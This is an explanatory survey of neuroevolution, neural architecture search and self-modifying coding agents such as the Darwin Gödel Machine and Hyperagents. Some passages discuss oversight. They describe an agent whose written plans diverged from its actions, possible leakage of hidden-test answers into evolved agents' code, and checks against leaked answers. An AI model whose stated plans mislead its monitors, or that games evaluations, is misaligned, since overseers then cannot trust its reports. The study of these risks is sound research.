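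HyperNEAT uses a CPPN to generate a neural network. An engineer places the nodes in a space, and the CPPN takes the coordinates of two nodes and returns the weight of the connection between them. *A Hypercube-Based Encoding* (Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci, 2009) reports working networks with more than eight million connections produced this way. The same CPPN can generate a network with more inputs without further evolution.

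With indirect encoding, the size of a mutation also doesn't reliably predict the size of its effect. Suppose an engineer places five inputs and five outputs at positions −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The CPPN assigns the weight exp(−(x₂ − x₁)²) to the connection from an input at x₁ to an output at x₂, so each input connects most strongly to the output at the same position. If a mutation changes just one number in the CPPN, the factor on x₁, from −1 to 1, the weight becomes exp(−(x₂ + x₁)²), and each input connects most strongly to the output at the mirror-image position, −x₁.

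The weight of the connection from the input at 1 to the output at 1 falls from 1 to about 0.02, while the weight of the connection to the output at −1 rises from 0.02 to 1. The mutation changes 16 of the 25 weights. In plain NEAT, changing one number in a connection gene would alter one weight. With 1,000 evenly spaced nodes in each layer and none at zero, the CPPN mutation would alter all one million weights. A reviewer who reads only a log of genome changes would see the same one-number edit in each case, so the reviewer has to compare the networks themselves.

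A variant called ES-HyperNEAT also lets evolution decide where the nodes go. It repeatedly divides the space into smaller squares and places nodes where the CPPN's output varies most (*Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates*, 2026). A mutation can then change the number of nodes as well as their connections.

Regular patterns don't suit every problem. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) cites studies in which HyperNEAT did poorly on some large problems, such as Atari games, and on problems where the right action changes abruptly from one situation to the next.

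### Evolving image classifiers

Google made the main attempt to scale up this approach between 2017 and 2020. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) began with 1,000 single-layer networks. A worker program picked two at random, deleted the less accurate one, and copied the other with a mutation. Mutations could insert or remove layers, change their size, or add shortcut connections. The mutated copy kept its parent's weights in every layer whose shape still matched, and ordinary training then adjusted the weights.

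Five evolutionary runs averaged 94.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the best network reached 94.6. The best hand-designed network in the comparison reached 96.7. When the program chose at random which networks to copy and delete, accuracy reached only 87.3 per cent, so selection mattered. When networks did not inherit weights, accuracy was 92.2 per cent. Unlike in NEAT, combining two parents brought no improvement in any of the three forms tested. Evolution also left surplus structure, including consecutive layers that were mathematically equivalent to a single layer.

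In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) got better results by limiting what evolution could change. People fixed the overall design, a stack built from two types of small module, and evolution chose only the operations and connections inside each type. All modules of a type shared the same design, so one mutation changed every copy, much as a CPPN mutation does.

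They also changed how the program removes networks. It kept a population of 100, and in each cycle it picked 25 networks at random and made a mutated copy of the most accurate one. It then removed the oldest network in the population, regardless of accuracy. A design could last only if its descendants also scored well after fresh training, which made it harder for one lucky score to dominate the search.

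The result, AmoebaNet-A, reached 83.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and was the first evolved image classifier to surpass hand-designed ones. Each search trained 20,000 models on 450 graphics processors over about seven days. Across five runs of each method, evolution found good designs sooner than reinforcement learning, in which a second network learns to propose designs. By the end, the two methods had found designs of about equal accuracy, and both beat random search.

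### Evolving the learning algorithm

In both projects, people supplied the layers and the training method. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of that help. Each candidate was a program with three parts, all initially empty: Setup prepared the memory, Predict turned an input into an answer, and Learn adjusted the memory after receiving the right answer. Mutations inserted, removed or altered instructions, which were drawn from a list of 65 basic mathematical operations. The list included no derivatives and no machine-learning concepts.

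Even for a trivial task, as few as one in 10¹² programs in such a space may be useful. The search tested thousands of programs per second on each processor core and skipped any that made the same predictions as an earlier one on a short trial. It rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, then found programs that beat them on simplified image tasks. These programs used known techniques such as averaging the weights over time. When examples were scarce, the search found a form of random noise that resembles dropout, a standard way to stop a network from memorising its data.

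The search therefore changed how a system learns as well as its structure. Real and colleagues kept the evaluator outside the evolving programs and used one set of tasks to search for programs and another to choose among them. They saved the CIFAR-10 test set for the final check and also tested the chosen program on other image datasets. The search produced a readable program, which is easier to inspect than a learning rule stored as millions of numbers.

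### Current uses

In 2026, researchers mostly use NEAT and its relatives for small networks. *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (2026) evolves networks that choose where electric vans recharge and how much. NEAT suits this task because it scores each simulated run as a whole, without working out how much each decision contributed. For the same reason, an overseer can't tell from a good score which decisions were sound.

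Other researchers use evolution to study behaviour. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) applies NEAT to chess-playing agents with eight modules. People fix each module's role, and evolution determines its internal structure. *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents* (2026) uses NEAT to study when simulated creatures use information from others.

Newer searches still use NEAT's methods. *Seq103* (2026) combines NEAT's historical markings and gradual growth to find compact networks for sequences. *TRON* starts evolution with connection patterns from biology instead of a minimal network. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) and *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) keep the evolutionary loop but use language models to guide the search for new designs.

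## How do programs and AI agents search for new architectures?

The evolutionary searches of Real and colleagues are examples of neural architecture search, a field whose methods have three parts. The search space is the set of designs a program may consider. The search strategy determines which design to try next. The performance estimate is a design's score, usually measured after a shortened training run because fully training every candidate would take too much computation.

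For the greenhouse network, an engineer might allow one to three hidden layers, each with 2, 4 or 8 neurons and one of two rules for negative sums. Each layer then has six possible forms, so the search space contains 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 designs. A program could try them at random or make small changes to good ones, and it could score each design after five passes through the records instead of 100. An overseer who knows the search space can list every design the program might produce. Scoring after five passes favours networks that learn quickly, which may not be the best ones after 100, and an overseer can see this if they know how the program scores designs.

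### Reinforcement learning, weight sharing and DARTS

Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, credit Zoph and Le with first showing, in 2017, that reinforcement learning could find networks competitive with hand-designed ones. Their controller, itself a neural network, writes a design one choice at a time, such as the size of a layer's filters and then the number of channels. A program trains the design and uses its accuracy on validation data as the reward R. In simplified form, the controller's weights then move in the direction

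Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) (R − b)

where aₜ is the choice at step t, P is the probability that the controller gave it, and b is an average of earlier rewards. Choices that appear in better-than-average designs become more likely.

Suppose the controller is equally likely to choose 4 or 8 channels. It chooses 8, and the network reaches an accuracy of 0.90 when the average so far is 0.85. With a learning rate of 1, the update raises the probability of choosing 8 from 50 to about 51 per cent. Training a whole network changes each of the controller's probabilities only slightly, so the search needs a great many networks.

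Weight sharing reduces this computation by training one large network, a supernet, that contains all the candidates. If a design has three layers with four options each, there are 64 possible designs. Training them separately means training 192 layers, but a supernet needs only 12, and a program can score any design by switching on its three layers. But each layer's weights have to work with many combinations of other layers, so a design that scores well in the supernet may not be the best when trained alone.

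DARTS, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang published in 2019, also uses a supernet but replaces the separate trials with gradual adjustment. It runs all the candidate operations on a connection at once and mixes their outputs with a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] · o(x)

Here o is an operation, such as a convolution, and αₒ is an adjustable number that sets the operation's share. Engineers call this a relaxation because it replaces a choice between separate options with a continuous quantity that gradients can improve.

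The search now has two sets of numbers to learn, the ordinary weights w and the architecture numbers α. DARTS treats this as a two-level optimisation:

minimise L_val(w\*(α), α) over α, where w\*(α) minimises L_train(w, α) over w

The inner level finds the best weights w for a given architecture α on the training data, and the outer level finds the architecture that does best on validation data with those weights. Solving the inner level exactly would require a full training run for every small change in α. DARTS approximates the solution with a single training step and alternates between updating α and updating w, so the search takes about as long as training one supernet.

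When the search ends, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest share on each connection and removes the others. Suppose a convolution, a skip connection (which passes its input through unchanged) and a pooling operation have α values of 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5, which give them shares of about 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11. If their outputs are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5, the mixture gives about 0.62, but the convolution alone gives 1.0. The final network therefore behaves differently from the mixture the search scored, and engineers have to retrain and test it separately.

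These methods search a space that people define in advance. Jeong and colleagues describe this as a limitation of all three, because each new kind of task needs a new space and an expert to design it.

### What the agents may change

A language model can write a new operation as code instead of choosing one from a list. The search space then contains almost any program that passes the automatic checks, so an overseer can no longer list the possible designs before the search starts.

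Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, built Genesys, in which agents design the block of code that a language model repeats in every layer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built ASI-Arch to redesign linear attention. Attention is the operation that relates the words in a text to each other. The computation needed for linear attention grows in proportion to the text's length, rather than with the square of the length as in a standard transformer. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the ASI-Arch paper under its earlier title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*.

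Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) split the work between two systems in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*. In AIRA-Compose, agents arrange basic computational building blocks into a model, and in AIRA-Design they write new attention mechanisms and training scripts. AgentNAS, by Jeong and colleagues, designs smaller networks for 17 tasks, from classifying images to reading heart recordings.

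| System | What the agents may change | Size of the candidates | Search budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesys | Code of the repeated block | 14 to 350 million parameters | 1,062 designs trained |
| ASI-Arch | Code of the attention layer | 20 million parameters, then 340 million and 1.3 billion | 1,773 experiments, about 20,000 GPU-hours including later checks |
| AIRA-Compose | Arrangement of building blocks | Millions of parameters, then 350 million to 3 billion | 24 hours |
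| AgentNAS | Whole network and training settings, then individual modules | Small enough for an 11-gigabyte graphics card | Up to 320 trials per task |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.

A design in Genesys takes four steps:

1. A program picks one or two parents from a tree of earlier designs. The tree starts with five human designs, including the transformer and Mamba2, a well-known alternative to it.
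2. One agent reads research papers and proposes a change, and another reviews the proposal. Three-quarters of the time the change replaces one unit of a parent. Otherwise it usually combines two parents, and occasionally it starts from scratch.
3. Further agents plan and write the code one unit at a time. An automatic checker tests each unit before they move on.
4. Other agents choose which designs to train. About 1,000 designs get a trial at 14 million parameters, and only five reach 350 million.

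A model can produce a working block of code with far less rewriting if it writes one unit at a time. Suppose a block has five units and the model gets each one right half the time. It will get all five right in only one of 32 attempts, so if it rewrites the whole block until it works, it will write 160 units on average. If it keeps each correct unit and retries only the failures, it will write ten on average. In Cheng and colleagues' test with 100 proposals, the full system produced valid code for 92 per cent, about 86 percentage points more than when a model was asked for the whole block at once. Without the automatic checker, the rate fell to 30 per cent.

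The checker also tests whether a block is causal, meaning that it predicts each word without using later ones. A block that uses later words can read the answer from its input. ASI-Arch has a similar test and also discards any candidate whose training loss falls more than 10 per cent below the baseline, because such a large improvement probably comes from leaked answers.

ASI-Arch's fitness function includes another model's opinion:

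Fitness = ⅓ [σ(loss improvement) + σ(benchmark improvement) + judge's score]

The function σ flattens large improvements so that neither measure can dominate. The judge is a language model that rates novelty, complexity, efficiency and elegance on a scale from 1 to 10, which the program converts to a scale from 0 to 1. A rise from 5 to 8 on the judge's scale therefore adds 3/9 × 1/3, or about 0.11, to the fitness. Xu and colleagues report that the judge's influence grew later in the search, because σ reduced the effect of further measured gains. They intended this, but it means that a language model's subjective ratings increasingly determined which architectures became parents.

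In AgentNAS, the language model first designs a complete network, called the seed, in up to 160 trials. It then divides the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. A conventional evolutionary search tries combinations of these alternatives in up to 160 further trials. There could be as many as 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations, but the alternatives form a finite list of parts that a person could inspect before the evolutionary search begins.

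### How good the new architectures are

At 350 million parameters, Genesys's best design, a transformer variant called Geogate, roughly matched the best human design, averaging 61.81 per cent across nine tasks compared with 61.78 for the standard GPT design. Cheng and colleagues report that the new designs outperformed or matched the human-designed baselines on six of the nine tasks, but that count uses whichever of the five new designs scored best on each task. Geogate by itself beat GPT on five tasks. The five new designs averaged 60.2 per cent and the five human designs 60.8.

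The search improved by building on its earlier experiments. Over the first 300 designs, the population's average fitness rose by 4.1 points, compared with 2.2 points when selection ignored the test results. It hardly rose at all when the agents could work only from the five starting designs.

ASI-Arch produced clearer gains, though small ones. In the first round, 1,350 of the 1,773 candidates beat the baseline, an existing linear-attention design called DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues selected about 150 for larger trials and describe 105 of these as state of the art. They then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The best scored 52.01 per cent across 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2. They base their statement that it improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did on these scores.

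The ratio sounds more impressive than the lead of 0.97 points. In the same comparison, another human design scored 6.6 points below DeltaNet on one test of yes-or-no questions, which alone lowered its average by almost half a point. The five new designs gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search and 0.29 points on six new ones, so the improvement carried over but was less than half as large.

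The new designs also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet, used 42 to 99 per cent more memory, and processed prompts at a little over half the speed. Xu and colleagues trained all the models on the same amount of text, so their comparison doesn't show which design would be best for a fixed amount of computing. This matters because people use linear attention to save computing.

Pepe and colleagues compare their agents' designs with a stronger baseline, Meta's Llama 3.2. The 14 architectures the agents found consistently outperformed Llama 3.2 when trained at one billion parameters. The versions called AIRAformer-D and AIRAhybrid-D improved accuracy on later tasks by 2.4 and 3.8 per cent. The agents were less successful at inventing attention mechanisms, and their best designs came within 2.3 and 2.6 per cent of the human record on two tests with long inputs. In a separate contest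 to write the best training script for a fixed time budget, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 beat the best published result.

AgentNAS beat the published baselines, including expert designs for particular tasks, on 11 of its 17 tasks. Most of these results come from a single run. On Spherical, an image task, the evolutionary search in that run reduced the error of the language model's design from 45.1 to 38.7 per cent. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the search reduced the average error only from 47.4 to 45.2 per cent. Across the six tasks they repeated, the search improved results significantly on three and made the average slightly worse on the other three.

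Jeong and colleagues also checked whether the gains came from the architecture or from better training settings. They took the first network the language model proposed for the Spherical task, which had an error of 77.3 per cent, and let the model adjust only the training settings for 160 trials. The error fell to 68.4 per cent. When the model could also change the architecture, the error fell to 45.1 per cent. Architecture made the larger difference on five of the six tasks.

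The choice of search space mattered more than the search strategy. Within the slots the language model had written, random search and evolution each won on three of the six tasks. On CIFARTile, a puzzle made from small photographs, random search reached an error of 11.3 per cent with 160 trials in this space, compared with 69.1 per cent with 1,000 trials in an earlier, human-defined space. The model therefore contributed most by defining the options, which people used to do. Every model tested could design a competitive seed, but weaker models sometimes wrote unusable alternatives for the slots.

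### Where the ideas come from

People still supply much of the material. Cheng and colleagues assembled a library of 297 papers for Genesys and chose its starting designs. For ASI-Arch, Xu and colleagues condensed about 100 papers into a knowledge base, chose the baseline and wrote the fitness function. In a shorter test, a knowledge base compiled by GPT-5.5 worked about as well, so people may not always be needed to compile the knowledge base.

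Xu and colleagues also asked a language model to classify the origin of each design idea. It attributed 52 per cent to the papers, 38 per cent to the system's earlier experiments and 10 per cent to the proposing model's own invention. Among the 105 best designs, the share from experiments rose to 45 per cent and the share of original ideas fell to 7 per cent. These labels are one model's judgement, but the best designs do consist mostly of new combinations of familiar parts, such as gates and convolutions.

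An agent that can change an architecture may also spend its time on other settings. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, examined this in 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos, run by two agents over 27 days. Differences in architecture explained 94 per cent of the variation in scores. Architecture therefore mattered among the designs tried, but the figure does not measure how well the agents chose. The agents also selected from a short list of six pretrained video or image models, five ways of combining frames and four ways of summarising the result.

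A comparison with random choices is a better measure of the agents' skill. After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision, a score with a maximum of 1, was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random configurations. However, Li elsewhere gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole campaign, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.985 figure. Much of the progress over the full campaign came from fixing four software bugs.

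### One agent over ten weeks

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave a single agent one research problem and recorded what it did over about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent had to improve an image classifier that relates channels to each other instead of different parts of the image. The researchers chose this unusual design so that the agent couldn't copy a standard recipe.

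The agent proposed one change at a time, wrote the code, ran the experiment and logged the result. It added the change to the current best design if accuracy improved, and reversed it otherwise. Over the first 67 of its roughly 100 proposals, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7 to 96.6 per cent, before the work moved on to harder datasets. The network also grew from 1.7 to 5.8 million parameters, so some of the gain may come from size.

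About 80 per cent of this improvement came from one early change, in which the agent added a feedforward layer, a standard component of transformers, to each attention block. After 13 proposals, progress almost stopped. Only 6 of the next 29 succeeded, with an average gain of 0.17 percentage points, and the agent kept proposing similar changes.

Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to research papers, explicitly allowed it to change the code and rewrote its instructions. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5 to 76 per cent, and accuracy began to improve again. Because they made all three changes together, the study can't show which of them helped.

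The agent did some things well. After a successful change, it usually ran another experiment, without being prompted, to isolate what had helped. It tested the common assumption that several attention heads work better than one, twice found that one worked better for this design, and kept the single head. Its log recorded the reason and result for every proposal, so a reviewer can trace how the final architecture came about.

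It was much worse at noticing when to change direction. After a bold idea failed, it made cautious proposals until a person intervened. It reused its CIFAR-10 training settings on a harder dataset, where several of them reduced accuracy, and rechecked them only after a person reminded it to. In the last phase, on ImageNet, it accepted 2 of 18 changes and raised accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 per cent, using a network that was 20 per cent larger.

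In that phase the agent repeatedly wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on the same component. A monitor that relied on the agent's written plans would have predicted the wrong changes. The agent also never proposed repeating an experiment with different random starts, though its instructions listed this as an option. It accepted some changes because of gains of around 0.1 points, which could have been luck.

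Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the rules they set. Keeping only changes that immediately improve the score rules out ideas that need a second change before they help. NEAT uses species to address this problem. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest maintaining several designs in parallel and reserving some trials for bold ideas, but they haven't tested either remedy.

They list nine human interventions and describe them all as strategic, with the detailed decisions left to the agent. The distinction between strategic and detailed decisions is not always clear. Before the last phase, people gave the agent five example directions, and its later proposals included versions of all five. The agent chose each change, but people considerably influenced the kinds of architecture it explored.

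### What leading laboratories disclose

These experiments show what agents can do when researchers give them a design problem, but not how the companies with the most capable models choose their architectures.

In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its internal use of AI. According to Fortune (2026), Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merges, and engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude's share of merged code was below 5 per cent before the preview release of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from models that wrote short snippets of code to agents that edit entire files, and discusses AI that fully builds its own successors as a future possibility.

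This is strong evidence that AI writes code at Anthropic, but only weak evidence that AI chooses architectures there. If an engineer decides to try a new attention layer and Claude writes all 2,000 lines of it, a person has still chosen the architecture. Conversely, an agent could change a model's architecture by editing one number in a settings file, such as increasing the number of layers from 24 to 32. Similarly, in Safdar and Saadeldin's study, the agent's first six proposals all concerned the basic architecture, yet only 2 of its first 42 proposals changed any code.

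The amount of code is also a poor measure of how fast research advances. Safdar and Saadeldin estimate that their project spent about 90 per cent of its time training networks or waiting for computers. If the agent had done all its other work instantly, the project would have finished only about 1.1 times as fast. A laboratory with more computers and many parallel experiments may gain more, but an eightfold increase in code doesn't imply an eightfold increase in tested architectures.

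To show how much AI shapes the design of its models, a laboratory would have to disclose who proposed each architectural change, who approved it and which experiments supported it. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent recorded most of this information during its normal work, so collecting it need not be difficult.

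## How do AI agents rewrite their own design?

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent spent ten weeks redesigning an image classifier, but its own code stayed the same. Other agents use the same loop of proposing, scoring and keeping changes to rewrite their own code. Such an agent needs a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement, because it will use the new code to make the next change.

### Proof before change

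Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set the strictest standard. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it proves that the rewrite helps. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function, which usually measures the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. While one part of the program deals with the outside world, another searches for a piece of new code together with a proof that

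u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching)

When the machine finds new code and a proof that switching to it now is better than waiting, it runs the code, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. The value of waiting accounts for every better rewrite that the machine might find later. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better as measured by the old one.

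Some of these proofs are easy. Suppose the machine has a million steps left and one subroutine will use 400,000 of them. A rewrite that doubles the subroutine's speed and takes 1,000 steps to install saves 199,000 steps. If spare steps can only add to the reward, the machine can prove that the rewrite helps without calculating the total reward in either case.

Most changes to an AI agent are harder to judge. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool may help, or it may confuse a language model that works better with a different setup. Nobody has axioms that describe a language model well enough to prove in advance which will happen. Even with such axioms, some improvements could be unprovable, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements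 unprovable. A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove, which limits the use of proof as a safeguard.

Finding a proof may take far too long even when one exists. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs and gives each one running time in proportion to its probability. In a language with ten equally likely instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the search could take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program directly. The machine could speed up its own search, but it would first have to prove that the faster version was better.

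Schmidhuber had already tried a more practical approach in the 1990s, the success-story algorithm. It lets a learning program modify itself, checks from time to time whether rewards have come faster since each change, and undoes any change after which they have not. The Darwin Gödel Machine also replaces proof with measured results, but it keeps many versions of the agent instead of one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

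The process starts with a single coding agent built around a frozen language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment. The agent can run commands, and it has an editing tool that can only view or overwrite whole files. Over 80 iterations, the system generates one new agent at a time:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive, which initially holds only the first agent.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
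3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. In the main experiment, a child that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140.
5. Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The program discards the others.

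The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working children it already has. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solved 50 per cent of its tasks and has four children, the second solved 30 per cent and has none, and the third solved 20 per cent and has none. Their weights are 0.100, 0.119 and 0.047, so their chances are about 38, 45 and 18 per cent. The second agent is the likeliest parent although the first scored much higher. No agent's chance falls to zero unless it solves every task, in which case the program leaves it out.

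Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench uses real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and the agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark.

The changes were ordinary improvements to software. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. They also made several attempts at a problem and used another model to choose the best attempt.

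On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose by 24 points, from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent, compared with a gain of 16.5 points on the full benchmark. A larger gain on those tasks is to be expected, because the search favoured agents that did well on them. The SWE-bench result comes entirely from tasks that guided the search, so it may also be somewhat high.

The diagnosis step creates another risk. Because o1 sees the hidden tests for the failed task, its request could in principle carry answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues told o1 to propose only general improvements, and they found no memorised answers when they inspected the logs and changes by hand.

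Tests on other tasks and models are stronger evidence against memorised answers. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although the search had never used Polyglot. When the researchers replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the first agent. Improvements from the Polyglot search, which had used OpenAI's o3-mini, carried over much less well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 36.8 per cent and the first agent 35.6. Many of those changes may have compensated for weaknesses that only o3-mini had.

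### Why the archive and the self-edits matter

Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to see what it contributes. In one, only the original agent made changes. In another, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version. They also tried always modifying the best version. The table gives the best scores in per cent, and the Polyglot scores are for the 50-task subset.

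| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always modify the latest version | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always modify the best version | 39.7 | 30.0 |

The first ablation suggests that the agents became better at changing themselves as well as at solving tasks. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of the child agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made every change.

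The version without an archive made almost no progress, because one bad change weakened the agent that had to make the next one. The archive also lets a search recover from a temporary drop in score. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a rule that rejected every drop would have ended that line of descent.

Extra spending may explain part of the difference between the full system and its two main ablations. All three versions ran for the same number of iterations, but a full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, whereas each ablation cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues report three runs of the full system on Polyglot, with an average of 40.7 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.3, but no repeat runs of the ablations.

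### Hyperagents: changing the procedure that makes changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on its tasks and its self-modification both being programming. If the task were writing poetry, an agent that got better at it would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. The fixed diagnosis step is another limit, because its instructions concern coding agents. *Hyperagents*, whose first author also led the earlier work, removes that fixed step.

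A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the assigned work, and the meta agent changes the program, including its own code. At the start, the meta agent receives the code, the results of earlier versions, the number of iterations left and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. The archive works much as before.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report the median with a 95 per cent confidence interval, which they calculated by resampling the five results 1,000 times. With so few runs, the interval can simply be the range from the worst run to the best, as it is in the experiment for which they list each run.

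On Polyglot, hyperagents raised the share of the 50 training tasks they solved from 0.140 to 0.340 (0.300–0.380). On the full benchmark, the share rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231–0.280). This is close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, even though nobody had designed the hyperagents' procedure for changing themselves for coding.

The other two fields were further from programming. In paper review, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robotics, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The agents practised by writing reward functions for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives scores on held-out tests.

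| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original instructions | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions adapted by people | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents, original meta agent makes every change | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
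| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the initial agent scored 0.0 in paper review because it gave answers in the wrong format, not because the language model could not judge papers. A working agent that guessed should get about half the answers right, and one version that accepted 99 per cent of papers was correct 49 per cent of the time. The hyperagents therefore gained about 0.2 over guessing, compared with about 0.7 over the initial agent. A median of zero for an ablated version probably means that most of its runs never fixed the format.

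A high score on this task also shows only that the agent agreed with past decisions, not that it could write a good review. The language model may have seen some of the outcomes during training.

In robotics, the existing solution simply rewarded height, which taught the robot to stand as tall as it could. The hyperagents' reward functions almost always led to jumping, which reaches higher. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted by hand often got stuck on standing. The hyperagents matched or slightly exceeded that version without needing hand adaptation, but their lead was not statistically significant in either field.

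The meta agents also built tools for their own later use. One recorded each generation's scores and stored conclusions about them. According to its notes, generation 55 judged papers with 63 per cent accuracy but was too harsh, and generation 66 over-corrected, accepting 94 per cent of papers with 52 per cent accuracy. The next change introduced stricter grounds for rejection. An overseer can read such notes, though they may be as unreliable as the written plans of Safdar and Saadeldin's agent.

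### Does the ability to improve carry over?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had learned something general by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. From each earlier run on paper review and robotics, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved the most, giving less weight to improvements in more distant descendants. They then kept the meta agent fixed while it produced new task agents for 50 iterations. Their measure, improvement@50, is the test score of the best new task agent (chosen by its score on separate validation problems) minus the initial task agent's test score.

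The original meta agent achieved a median improvement of 0.0 (0.0–0.130). Meta agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also achieved 0.0 (0.0–0.010), while those from the hyperagents achieved 0.630 (0.540–0.630).

A further test transferred each of the hyperagent's two parts separately. The improvement was 0.620 (0.550–0.660) with only the meta agent and 0.100 (0.0–0.560) with only the task agent. The hyperagents' useful learning was therefore mainly about how to make changes, rather than how to do the earlier tasks better.

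The initial agent again scored zero and gave answers in the wrong format, so part of the 0.630 must come from learning to give a valid answer. Another experiment gives a better idea of the size of the advantage. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents keep changing their meta agents on the grading task for 200 iterations. Those that began with earlier experience reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and those that began from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680), a difference that was not significant. Earlier experience helped the agents improve sooner, but there is little evidence that it raised their final scores.

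Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, on fixed tasks and with unchanged language models. Iterations are also a poor measure of speed, because later agents may call the language model more often in each one. To show acceleration, researchers would need to find that the same amount of computing produces larger gains as the meta agent improves.

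### Writing tools in the middle of a task

The systems above make each change between rounds of testing, whereas the agent in *Live-SWE-agent* writes its tools while it works on a problem. It is an existing agent of about 100 lines of code, with added instructions on how to write a tool and a prompt after every step to consider whether a new tool would help.

Some of the tools are general, such as an editing tool the agent wrote that prints a warning when it can't find the text to be replaced. A standard command for replacing text gives no such warning, so an edit can fail without the agent noticing. Other tools suit only one problem. To fix a fault in software for libraries, the agent wrote a program that displays the contents of files in MARC, a format for catalogue records. It could hardly have written this program in advance, because it first had to discover that the fault involved MARC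 files.

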